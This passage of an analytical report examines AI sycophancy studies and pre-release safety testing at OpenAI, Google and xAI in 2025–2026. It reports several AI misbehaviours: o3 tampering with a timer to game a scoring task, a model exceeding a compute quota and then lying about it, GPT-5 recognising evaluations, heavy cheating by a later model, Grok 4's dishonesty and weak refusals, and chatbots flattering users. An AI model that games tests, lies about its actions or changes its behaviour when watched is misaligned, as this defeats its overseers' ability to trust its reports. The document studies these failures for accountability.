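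When Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title, they added an experiment with 801 people that varied whether participants believed the reply came from a human or an AI. Participants still preferred sycophantic replies, and across all three experiments they rated the quality of those replies 9–15% higher. They often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". People in the rating study had identified sycophantic chatbots easily, but they had been asked specifically about agreement and obsequiousness. Someone who only wants advice about a quarrel may not think to check for either.

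The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared a flattering model with one that told people they had behaved badly, so participants may have been avoiding condemnation more than seeking praise. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. All their participants were in the United States.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Cheng and Lee are among the authors, so this is a follow-up and not an independent replication. In one of its five studies, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, in random order and without labels, and then chose which one they most wanted to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI, compared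 with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging AI more often cited objective advice.

The same team assigned 1,364 people to one of the three AIs or to a group without any AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. After each session, users of the sycophantic AI reported feeling better and more understood than users of the neutral one, and found the conversation more helpful. But by the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70). The researchers found this harm only because they asked about life outside the chat.

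Outside personal advice, users' preference for sycophantic AI is less clear. In the two user studies in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants used AI for everyday tasks and rated an "objective" persona lowest on respect, satisfaction and trust. But they did not rate either of two sycophantic personas significantly differently from the ordinary AI. They seem to have disliked a markedly detached assistant but gained little from extra flattery. The lack of a difference could also reflect how friendly the ordinary AI already was. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. OpenAI's A/B test compared HH with a predecessor from the same family, so it could show only whether users liked the change. It would not have revealed a high level of flattery in both versions.

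The best evidence from real use concerns another company's chatbot, Anthropic's Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a thumbs-up more often than usual. People who rate chatbots may differ from other users, and a conversation with this potential did not necessarily harm the user. But the ratings came from ordinary users and were the same type that OpenAI had used as a reward signal. Severe cases were also rare. The most common kind, a serious risk to the user's grasp of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, too few to noticeably affect an average rating even if every such user had complained.

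Human preferences are probably not the only source of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human choices and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, with many ties. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that preference data was not consistently more sycophantic than the example answers that models imitate earlier in training. A model may therefore tend to flatter before it is trained on human preferences. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, in which the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data strengthened a tendency that the primary reward signal had been restraining.

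### How much should a tester's unease count?

If users reward flattery, a good A/B result is weak evidence about whether a model flatters them. The testers' vague complaint that HH felt off was also limited evidence. A second invented example shows how a company could weigh the two.

Suppose 5% of proposed updates are bad. Testers flag 70% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. The A/B test passes 80% of the bad updates and 90% of the good ones, and its errors are unrelated to the testers' errors. Out of 1,000 updates, 50 are bad, and 28 of those are both flagged and passed (50 × 0.7 × 0.8). Of the 950 good updates, 171 are both flagged and passed (950 × 0.2 × 0.9). An update that testers flag and the A/B test passes therefore has a 28 in 199 chance of being bad, or about 14%.

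The testers' flag raises the probability that the update is bad from 5% to about 16%. The successful A/B test lowers it only to 14%, because most bad updates also pass the test. The update is still probably fine, with odds of about six to one in its favour, so someone who released it could reasonably say that the testers were more likely wrong than right.

Whether to release it depends on the stakes as well. Suppose that holding the update back always costs the same and would reveal any fault. Holding it is then right if 14% of the harm from a bad release exceeds the cost of delay, which means that the harm must be more than about seven times that cost. The answer changes considerably with the assumptions:

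| Changed assumption | Probability that the update is bad | Hold if harm exceeds the cost of delay by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 7 times |
| Testers flag 5% of good updates | 40% | 2.5 times |
| Testers flag 50% of good updates | 6% | 16 times |
| Only 1% of updates are bad | 3% | 33 times |
| 20% of updates are bad | 44% | 2.3 times |
| A/B test passes only 20% of bad updates | 4% | 25 times |
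| A/B test passes 95% of bad updates | 16% | 6 times |

The last row is the closest match to flattery. If users like a fault, bad updates pass the A/B test more often than good ones, so a pass is weak evidence that something is wrong. Users' approval therefore should not have reassured OpenAI about flattery.

OpenAI could not have known all these rates precisely. By its own count, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, too few to distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 20%. But the threshold of seven was probably easy to meet in April. A delay would have left users without a modest improvement for a few days. A bad release could produce harmful answers like one that Georgetown Law cites, in which ChatGPT told a user it was proud of them after they reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. Many bad updates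 would do far less damage, so a company should not assume the worst case for every complaint about tone.

A quick test for the problem the testers reported would reduce the uncertainty and shorten the delay. Suppose a sycophancy evaluation catches 90% of bad updates and wrongly fails 10% of good ones. If the flagged update fails, the probability that it is bad rises from 14% to about 60%, and the company has a strong reason to hold it. If the update passes, the probability falls to about 2%, and the company can release it with much more confidence than another round of user ratings could give it.

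## How much testing and safety reporting accompanied the spring 2025 releases?

OpenAI could have tested HH for flattery quickly because some of its staff already suspected the problem. Most faults in a new model come without such a hint, so testers have to search for them. What they find depends on how long they have, which version of the model they get and what the company tells them about it. Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its testers far less time than it used to.

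### "Just days" for o3

Eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers, said they now had "just days" to evaluate a new model, down from several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI was about to release o3, a model that works through a long internal chain of reasoning before it answers. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months. One current tester called the new pace "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

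The newspaper's sources also made two complaints that are easier to check than a general lack of time. The first concerned fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrow set of data. OpenAI had committed to testing for dangerous misuse, including by fine-tuning models to see how much they could help someone build a biological weapon. According to the newspaper, it had run these tests only on older, weaker models. The Decoder adds that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini included a result for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o but not of any newer model. The second complaint was that testers worked on checkpoints instead of the model released to users, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

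Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI pointed to its automated tests, said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and noted that no common standard requires fine-tuning. Automated tests do save time, and OpenAI had used the six months with GPT-4 to make the model safer as well as to test it. The drop from six months to days therefore exaggerates the loss of testing, though outsiders cannot say by how much.

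The system card that OpenAI (2025) published on 16 April, with the release of o3 and the smaller o4-mini, addresses part of the criticism. OpenAI tested checkpoints throughout training, then ran a final round of automated tests on the versions it planned to launch. Outside assessors received those versions as well as earlier checkpoints, and the American and British government AI institutes had early access. Test results from a checkpoint are less informative about the released model if the model changes substantially afterward. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, tested a preview of o3 in December 2024, and OpenAI confirmed in April that the released model was different. However, those versions were four months apart, and a checkpoint from the last week of training may be very close to the final model.

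The complaint about fine-tuning is better supported. OpenAI did make "helpful-only" versions of o3 and o4-mini, trained to answer even dangerous requests, so that refusals would not hide what the models knew. But this training adds no specialist knowledge. The system card reports no biological tests of a version fine-tuned on specialist data, and OpenAI acknowledged that more fine-tuning could reveal abilities it had not observed. The omission matters because OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have put them in its High risk category. A modest gain from fine-tuning could change the result for a model that close to the threshold, so it needs a more careful test than a model far below it.

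METR evaluated earlier checkpoints of both models over 15 days, and OpenAI shared some of its internal results to help. METR estimated that o3 could complete tasks that take humans about an hour and a half, with a 50% success rate. This "time horizon" was longer than METR's earlier trend had predicted. METR also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of attempts. In one task that involved speeding up a calculation, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer so that its program appeared to finish almost instantly.

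METR warned that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected more effort to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR did not conclude that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that o3 and o4-mini schemed less than OpenAI's earlier o1 but still deceived people in some realistic tasks. In one task, the testers gave a model 100 credits of computing time and told it not to change the quota. The model raised the quota to 500, and when an administrator asked about this, it claimed to have stayed within the limit. Apollo thought catastrophic harm unlikely but warned of smaller harms, such as a model lying about faulty code. OpenAI did not say how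 long Apollo had to test the models.

OpenAI published all this on launch day, so it is hard to argue that it hid bad news about o3. The best evidence that it cut testing short is the missing biological fine-tuning, if OpenAI had meant its commitment to cover every major model. METR's remark shows that an outside evaluator would have used more time, but not that more time would have changed the decision to launch.

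### What more time would buy

Testers miss some faults in a short evaluation more for lack of computing power than for lack of time. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1%, o3's overall rate of cheating, a hundred runs give a 63% chance and three hundred give 95%. A company can do three hundred runs in parallel in a day. It still has to choose the right tasks, because o3's rate of cheating varied widely between tasks and was about 21% on the calculation task. Testers who happened to leave out such tasks might have thought the model more honest than it was.

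Searching by hand for ways around a model's safeguards takes longer. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to do this. They worked for about 380 hours over ten days and reported 46 possible ways, three of which produced specific information that OpenAI thought practically useful for making biological weapons. At that rate, the same team working for only three days would have had about a 40% chance of finding none of the three. OpenAI said that another safeguard, a program that monitors the model's answers, would have blocked all three, but a team that found none could not have checked whether that safeguard worked.

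Testers also need time to work out what their results mean. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025, its headline estimate of the model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR then read through failed runs and found seven faulty tasks, and leaving them out raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. A monitoring program also flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and staff confirmed 14 by hand. If METR had counted successful cheating as legitimate and also dropped the faulty tasks, the estimate would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly double the headline figure. None of this changed METR's view that the model posed little risk, though it might have with a more capable model.

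Dangers that nobody has thought of yet are the hardest to find quickly. People who tested GPT-4 found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into their work, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). This is the most direct evidence that a test lasting days can stop too early, but it is one anecdote about a model unlike anything the testers had handled before, and later testers could start from what GPT-4's testers had learned.

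A model that recognises a test can behave better for as long as the test lasts, so giving evaluators more time does little to help. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being evaluated and changed its approach in response, and in one run it correctly named METR's task. To detect such behaviour, evaluators need to see the model's reasoning and know how the company trained it.

### How METR's access changed

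METR's access to OpenAI's models improved considerably after o3, mostly in what it could see and much less in how long it had.

| Model | Time | Version tested | Access to reasoning | Information from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints | None mentioned | Some internal test results |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 weeks | Not stated | In some tests | All the key background METR requested |
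| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2 weeks | Early checkpoint, then the final one | In some tests | Answers to a checklist |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Not stated | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Yes | Updated answers and reports of internal incidents |

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls the GPT-5 evaluation "a big step forward". OpenAI answered a list of questions about the model, stating among other things that it had not trained GPT-5 in a way that would directly push it to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. METR reviewed 789 runs with an automated monitor and found no clear evidence that the model was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's answers made METR much more confident in its conclusions, but relying on such answers means trusting the company. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and had assumed they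 were true.

That evaluation also shows that testers can have much less usable time than the official testing period suggests. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the second was the final version, but a day later it warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Almost all the results METR published date from after the warning, so it had two days of usable testing before the preliminary report, out of its two weeks with the model. Nothing suggests that OpenAI intended this. But the episode supports the former employee's complaint about checkpoints, since a company that is still changing a model can use up its testers' time without shortening the schedule.

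By June 2026, METR (2026) had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, its unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. The measurements were still less informative than those for o3, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither number robust.

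METR also had doubts about testing just before launch. In April 2025 it said that such capability testing is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", The Decoder reported. In discussing GPT-5, it explained that some of the dangers it studies, such as theft of the model or an AI that greatly accelerates AI research, arise as soon as a company has the model, so the best time for precautions has passed by the time METR gets access. Early in 2026 METR partly addressed this problem by examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

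METR takes no payment for this work, but it is not fully independent. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR says that this review did not change its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, and that the public should not regard the evaluation as formal oversight.

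### Reports that came late or not at all

OpenAI had hurried its testers on o3 but published the results promptly. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it may not have rushed that work, but for three weeks it published nothing that would let anyone judge the tests.

| Release | Public access | Safety report | Delay | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days | Limited release |
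| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days | "Experimental" release |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | None | – | Not a frontier model |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 16 April | 16 April | None | – |

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the model was an experimental release. She said that Google had already done safety and adversarial testing and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Google published the card before general availability, which came in June. But the first card had little detail and did not mention Google's own safety framework, so readers could not tell how the model had performed in the tests for severe risks. Later documentation referred to outside testers without naming them. Google also disclosed later that the model's cyber skills had passed an early-warning threshold, a sign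 that a successor might soon become dangerous. Security staff at other organizations could have used that information in March.

In August TIME reported that the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. In an open letter organised by PauseAI, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it made in Seoul. They asked the company to say when it considers a model "deployed" and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the institute, had examined its models.

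Google's answer about the institute is defensible, since the Seoul text left outside testing to each company's discretion. The answer is weaker on the promise to be open about outsiders' role, because a reference to unnamed testers explains very little. A check after release also cannot influence the decision to release. OpenAI had given the same institute early access to o3, so an earlier check was feasible, at least for a company willing to arrange it.

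None of this shows that Google tested the model badly or overrode a warning.

### Are "experimental" and "not frontier" fair categories?

A company can fairly publish less about an "experimental" model if it also limits who can use it, because few people are then exposed to the model's faults and a full model card might describe a version that is about to be replaced. But within days of the launch, Google opened its model to everyone who used the free Gemini app. The "experimental" label indicated that the model might change, but it didn't reduce those users' exposure to its faults. Since Google said it had already done the safety tests, it could have published provisional results and revised them later.

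Deep research is a better example of a limited release. OpenAI first offered it only to subscribers who paid $200 a month, and published the promised card on the day it opened the tool to people on cheaper plans. But OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices make biological threats first appeared in that card, so outsiders learned of it only after the tool had been in use for more than three weeks. Limiting access reduces the harm users might do or suffer, but governments and other researchers need a warning like that even when few people have access.

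OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a separate system card for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model". When OpenAI added it to ChatGPT in May, Heidecke said that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3 in intelligence and introduced no new ways of interacting with a model. The implied reasoning is that if a stronger model has passed the tests for severe risks, a weaker one from the same company should pass too. This is a sensible rule of thumb, and it spares testers from repeating expensive work on every release.

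But OpenAI's own results include exceptions. In the outside tests of hacking skill, the smaller o4-mini solved nine of the 13 medium-difficulty challenges and o3 solved seven. A few months later, the small version of GPT-5 did much better than the main one in OpenAI's simulated attacks on computer networks. The rule is even less reliable for behaviour that has little to do with capability. When OpenAI asked the two April models questions about people, o4-mini made up answers 48% of the time and o3 33%. o4-mini was also worse at obeying a developer's instructions when a user contradicted them. HH was a minor update to an existing model, and the problem with it was its manner.

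OpenAI could fairly have skipped a full round of severe-risk tests for GPT-4.1, but it should still have published a safety report at launch. With little effort, the company could have written a few pages on how often the model refused harmful requests, resisted attempts to trick it and invented facts, and explained which severe-risk tests it had left out and why. In May OpenAI put safety scores for GPT-4.1 on a new public web page, a month after developers had started building products with the model.

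## Was Grok 4 tested for safety before it was released?

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report, and it did not answer when Nolan asked whether one existed. Google and OpenAI, by contrast, gave reasons for publishing safety reports late or not at all. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. He was probably right, because xAI published results from such tests six weeks after the launch. But it did not say when it ran them, so outsiders cannot tell what the company knew on 9 July.

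### The antisemitic posts came from a different model

The day before Grok 4 launched, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, Musk's social network. The posts came from Grok 3, not Grok 4, according to CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update*. Zvi Mowshowitz also called the incident "distinct from Grok 4" in *No Grok No*, written hours before the launch. In its apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model".

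xAI blamed a software change that had brought back some old instructions. In the part of its 12 July statement that Willison (2025) quoted, the company singled out three of them. They told Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, to understand the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, Grok joined in with hateful threads when it should have refused. According to a fuller copy on a Dutch website, *groks instructies*, the change went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and xAI switched the bot off about 16 hours later. Musk's own explanation was that Grok had been "too eager to please". HH had a similar fault, although HH's came from training.

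The incident shows little about how Grok 4 was tested, but more about xAI's release process. In the same statement, xAI said that it evaluates each new model before connecting it to the bot on X, then tests and red-teams the two together. It said it also runs tests before changing the bot. Either xAI did not run those tests on the 7 July change, or the tests missed the problem. xAI's description does not mention dangerous capabilities, so it does little to support Hendrycks.

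xAI also gave Grok 4 an instruction that it had just taken away from Grok 3. Over the weekend of 4 July, it had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported. The company removed the line from Grok 3, apparently because of the antisemitic posts. On 11 July Willison (2025), in *Grok*, found nearly the same line in Grok 4's system prompt and was surprised to see it there. xAI may have decided that the line was harmless, since its investigation blamed the older instructions. It has not explained why Grok 3 had to lose the line and Grok 4 could keep it.

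xAI arguably should have postponed Grok 4 until it understood the incident. A faulty change had just got past its checks, and the company did not publish the cause until three days after the launch. But the fault was in the bot on X, and delaying a different model would not have fixed it. Nobody has reported whether xAI considered a delay.

### What did the critics know?

The best-known criticism came from researchers at two of xAI's rivals. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* quotes his complaint that xAI had published no system card and no information about safety tests. Barak said that Grok gave advice on dangerous subjects, and that users sometimes had to work harder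 to get such answers even from DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model with weak safeguards. He thought it "unclear if any safety training was done". He also worried about Grok's "companion mode", which he said amplified emotional dependence.

Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems of their own, but said that, unlike xAI, they at least assessed safety before release and documented what they found.

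Barak and Marks had an interest in criticising xAI, but anyone could check that the system card was missing. Marks could not know, however, that xAI hadn't tested the model. In another post, which Nolan quotes, he wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. That was a better question, and xAI could have answered it by publishing a system card.

Hendrycks called the claim that xAI had run no dangerous-capability tests "false". According to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a conference biography, he had advised xAI since 2023 for a symbolic salary of $1 and held no equity. He so had little money at stake, though his reputation could suffer if the company behaved badly. Neither Nolan nor Al-Sibai gives a date for the tests he mentioned. Grok 4 was already on sale when he replied, so xAI could have run some of them after the launch.

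Hendrycks and Barak could both be right. A dangerous-capability test measures, for instance, how well a model can answer questions about handling viruses. It does not measure whether the model will answer them for anyone who asks, and running the test does not make the model safer. A company could find that its model has dangerous capabilities, release it with weak safeguards, and still truthfully say that it had run the test.

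xAI did arrange an outside check of Grok 4's reasoning before the launch. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, told Scientific American that his organisation had tested the model on questions xAI had never seen and had approved the results slide in the launch presentation. The company published no comparable check of the model's safety that day. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged xAI to do more risk assessment and to publish its evaluations in future model cards.

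### The faults that users found

Within two days of the launch, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison bought a subscription and reproduced this on his first attempt by asking about a political conflict. The model's visible reasoning included a search for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports that the model did the same when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked about harmless subjects such as fruit.

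Nothing in the system prompt told the model to do this, and Willison thought the behaviour was probably unintended. His best guess was that Grok 4 used Musk's views as a guide when users asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. When Willison asked what people in general should think, the model consulted a wider range of sources. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July and added an instruction to reason independently of Musk, the company and earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder reported that xAI had already said it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

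xAI's testers could have found this fault with very little effort. Even if Grok 4 searched for Musk's views on only a quarter of political questions, ten questions would have had about a 94% chance of revealing it. Perhaps the testers did not ask for the model's opinions, or did not read its reasoning. They may also have noticed the searches and decided that these did not matter, which would make the case more like HH, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

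Another fault would have been harder to predict, because it involved a meme that no test could have included before 8 July. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found jokes about "MechaHitler", so the older model's posts had begun to influence the new model's answers.

The weak refusals were more dangerous. Al-Sibai reported that an anonymous researcher on the forum LessWrong tried Grok 4 and concluded that it had "no meaningful safety guardrails". Zachary Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, later wrote the same about the July version in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, though he may have relied on the same trials. These reports and Barak's complaint are decent evidence that users could get dangerous answers without much trickery. But nobody published a count, so it is unclear how often Grok 4 refused.

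### The card of 20 August

xAI published a model card 42 days after the launch, a delay almost twice as long as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives separate results for the version in its own web app and the version it sells through an API, which developers build into their products. A jailbreak is an attempt to talk a model out of its safeguards.

| Test | What the score counts | API | Web app |
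|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Correct answers about laboratory work with viruses (human experts: 22.1%) | 60% | 71% |
| BioLP-Bench | Accuracy at finding mistakes in biological protocols (human experts: 38.4%) | 47% | 44% |
| Refusals | Harmful requests answered | 0% | 0% |
| Refusals with a user jailbreak | Harmful requests answered | 0% | 1% |
| AgentHarm | Malicious multi-step tasks the model agreed to do | 14% | – |
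| MASK | Questions on which the model contradicted its own beliefs | 43% | – |

xAI named biology as its area of highest concern. Grok 4 scored about three times as high as the experts on the virology test, in which the model has to work out what went wrong in an experiment. It beat them by only six to nine percentage points on BioLP-Bench, in which it has to find errors in written laboratory instructions. xAI removed the model's safeguards for these tests, much as OpenAI had with o3.

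The comparison with experts is inexact because xAI used only the text questions from the virology benchmark, which also includes images, and did not state whether the experts answered the same selection. If the experts also answered the image questions, and those are harder, the comparison exaggerates Grok 4's advantage. Answering questions is also different from doing the work in a laboratory. xAI made a similar point, that a high score shows a greater ability to help with weapons but "not necessarily increased risk".

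MASK measures dishonesty with 1,000 questions. Each puts the model in a situation where a lie would be useful, and the model's answer is compared with what it says it believes when asked separately. In one, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Grok 4 contradicted its stated belief on 43% of the questions, below the 50% limit in xAI's risk framework.

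The other 57% includes evasive answers and questions on which the model had no consistent belief, so it was not necessarily honest on all of them. Stein-Perlman notes that Grok 2 lied on 63% of the questions and gave honest answers on only 14%. xAI had also told Grok 4 in its system prompt to be honest. It wrote that this sharply reduced deception, but did not publish the rate without the instruction.

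Stein-Perlman argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk, since a model that lies because its instructions push it to is not pursuing its own secret goals. That is a good objection to using the score to measure whether humans could lose control of the model. But the result matters to anyone dealing with a business that uses Grok 4, because the model will often lie on the business's behalf.

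Grok 4's model card includes a test for sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process lacked in April. The test, taken from a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, measures how much less accurate a model becomes when the user suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4 scored a low 0.07. The test does not cover excessive praise, so OpenAI's HH might have passed it. xAI also measured political bias by asking mirrored questions about opposing groups and comparing the tone of the answers. Grok 4 scored 0.36 on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (significant bias). This test would probably have missed Grok 4's searches for Musk's views, because it does not examine where an answer came from.

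xAI wrote thousands of harmful requests in several languages and had another model judge whether Grok 4 refused them properly. xAI reported that Grok 4 almost never failed to refuse, the result that is hardest to reconcile with what users saw. After xAI had published the card, Stein-Perlman found that Grok 4 still answered a direct request for dangerous chemical information. When he tried again later, the safeguards worked.

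Stein-Perlman suspects that xAI's requests were unrealistic because they openly stated a wish to do harm. xAI's own description supports him. The company wrote that the requests demonstrated "clear intent" to commit crimes, and it counted it as a strength that Grok 4 refused only when the intent was clear. Someone who wants help with a weapon has no reason to reveal their intent, so a model could refuse almost all of xAI's requests and still answer a dangerous question in neutral wording. The 14% on AgentHarm, without any jailbreak, is another reason not to treat the zeros as a general measure of safety. Stein-Perlman adds that xAI did not report any red-teaming of the safeguards.

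The card also includes no test of emotional dependence, the danger Barak had associated with companion mode. xAI did not evaluate radiological or nuclear knowledge either, arguing that governments restrict the relevant information and materials. That argument is reasonable for a model in 2025, but by the same reasoning xAI would never need to run the tests.

### Can results from August describe the July model?

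xAI wrote that the card covers the versions "now available to our customers". By then it had put a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks into the system prompt, and it was filtering requests about biological and chemical weapons. The company found that the policy made Grok 4 refuse "far more harmful requests", which means that the model had refused far fewer without it. xAI did not publish that lower rate or say when it had introduced each safeguard. The near-zero results therefore cannot show what protected users in July.

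The biology scores are more informative about the launch version, because xAI measured them without safeguards. The company may have changed the underlying model after July, for instance to stop the searches for Musk's views, but such a change is unlikely to have added much to its knowledge of virology. Grok 4 probably had most of this knowledge when it went on sale.

If xAI ran the biology tests before 9 July, it knew that Grok 4 could outscore experts and released it with safeguards that users soon found weak. If it ran them later, it decided to launch without the results. Either would be a serious criticism, since xAI cited these capabilities in August as its reason for adding filters. The tests were available before the launch, as BioLP-Bench dates from 2024 and the virology test, which Hendrycks co-wrote, dates from April 2025. In its defence, xAI may have had some filters in July that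 the critics happened to get around, but it would need to publish the dates to show this.

### The missing reference to the UK institute

The first version of the card contained stronger evidence about biology than the current one. Stein-Perlman reports that on 21 or 22 August xAI deleted a paragraph on tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The company did not announce the change, and the card is still dated 20 August.

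Stein-Perlman reproduced the deleted text. According to xAI's summary, the institute had found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk" of helping a non-expert create a chemical or biological weapon, as did other advanced models already in use. It had also found that Grok 4 fell short of human professionals in a realistic hacking test. xAI removed the weapons finding but kept the more reassuring hacking result, which it now attributes to unnamed "third-party testing".

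The deletion looks bad, but it may have an innocent explanation. The institute might have objected to xAI's wording, or xAI might have lacked permission to publish the findings. Stein-Perlman says he does not know what happened, though he finds it "somewhat suspicious" that xAI kept the claim and dropped the evaluator's name. He is also the only source for the deletion, although the surviving card is consistent with his account, since it does not name the testers and its date is unchanged.

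The deletion matters because the institute had addressed whether the model could help someone without training, which xAI's test scores do not show. The institute's comparison with other models is also a partial defense of xAI, since Grok 4 did not seem to have introduced a new danger. But the institute compared what the models could do without safeguards. Grok 4 would have been easier to misuse than its rivals if its safeguards in July were weaker. The deleted paragraph did not give a date for the institute's tests, so they may not have informed the launch decision.

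### Which failure does the evidence support?

The evidence firmly supports only one of the three failures, that xAI didn't publish its test results at launch. It released Grok 4 without a model card and published no safety results for six weeks, although it already had some by mid-July if Hendrycks was right. xAI has only partly corrected this failure, because the card has no dates and no longer mentions the institute's findings.

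There is less evidence that xAI cut a test short. Critics of o3 could point to biological fine-tuning as work that OpenAI had left out, but nobody has named a planned test of Grok 4 that xAI abandoned or hurried. The faults that users quickly found suggest that xAI's testing was too narrow, even if it ran every test it had planned.

None of the critics or journalists describes an xAI employee who objected to the launch, and neither do xAI's July statements or its model card. This is only weak evidence that nobody objected, because xAI's statements explained particular faults and did not discuss how it had decided to release Grok 4. The public first learned of the doubts about HH because OpenAI disclosed them. Even if no xAI employee objected, a biology result from before 9 July would have been a warning.

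## Did competition cause these decisions?

xAI gave no reason for launching Grok 4 without a safety report. Competition is the obvious guess, and many people explain the other launches of 2025 in the same way: the companies hurried because their rivals did. That may be right, but a company can also neglect a check because it is badly managed, or because the faulty product is popular.

### The argument from incentives

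The argument that launch incentives overpower safety checks has five steps:

1. A company sees the gain from a release quickly and can measure it in users, revenue and benchmark scores.
2. The harm comes later, is uncertain, and falls partly on people outside the company.
3. A company that waits loses ground to rivals that do not.
4. A check without binding force can only persuade. The people it has to persuade see the gain and the cost of waiting more clearly than the harm.
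5. Over many releases, such checks therefore give way too often, even if everyone involved means well.

The leaders of AI companies make this argument, mostly about catastrophic risks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation, according to Semafor. These leaders have an interest in the argument because it partly excuses them. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, also conclude that there is a real collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, yet each gains by going ahead.

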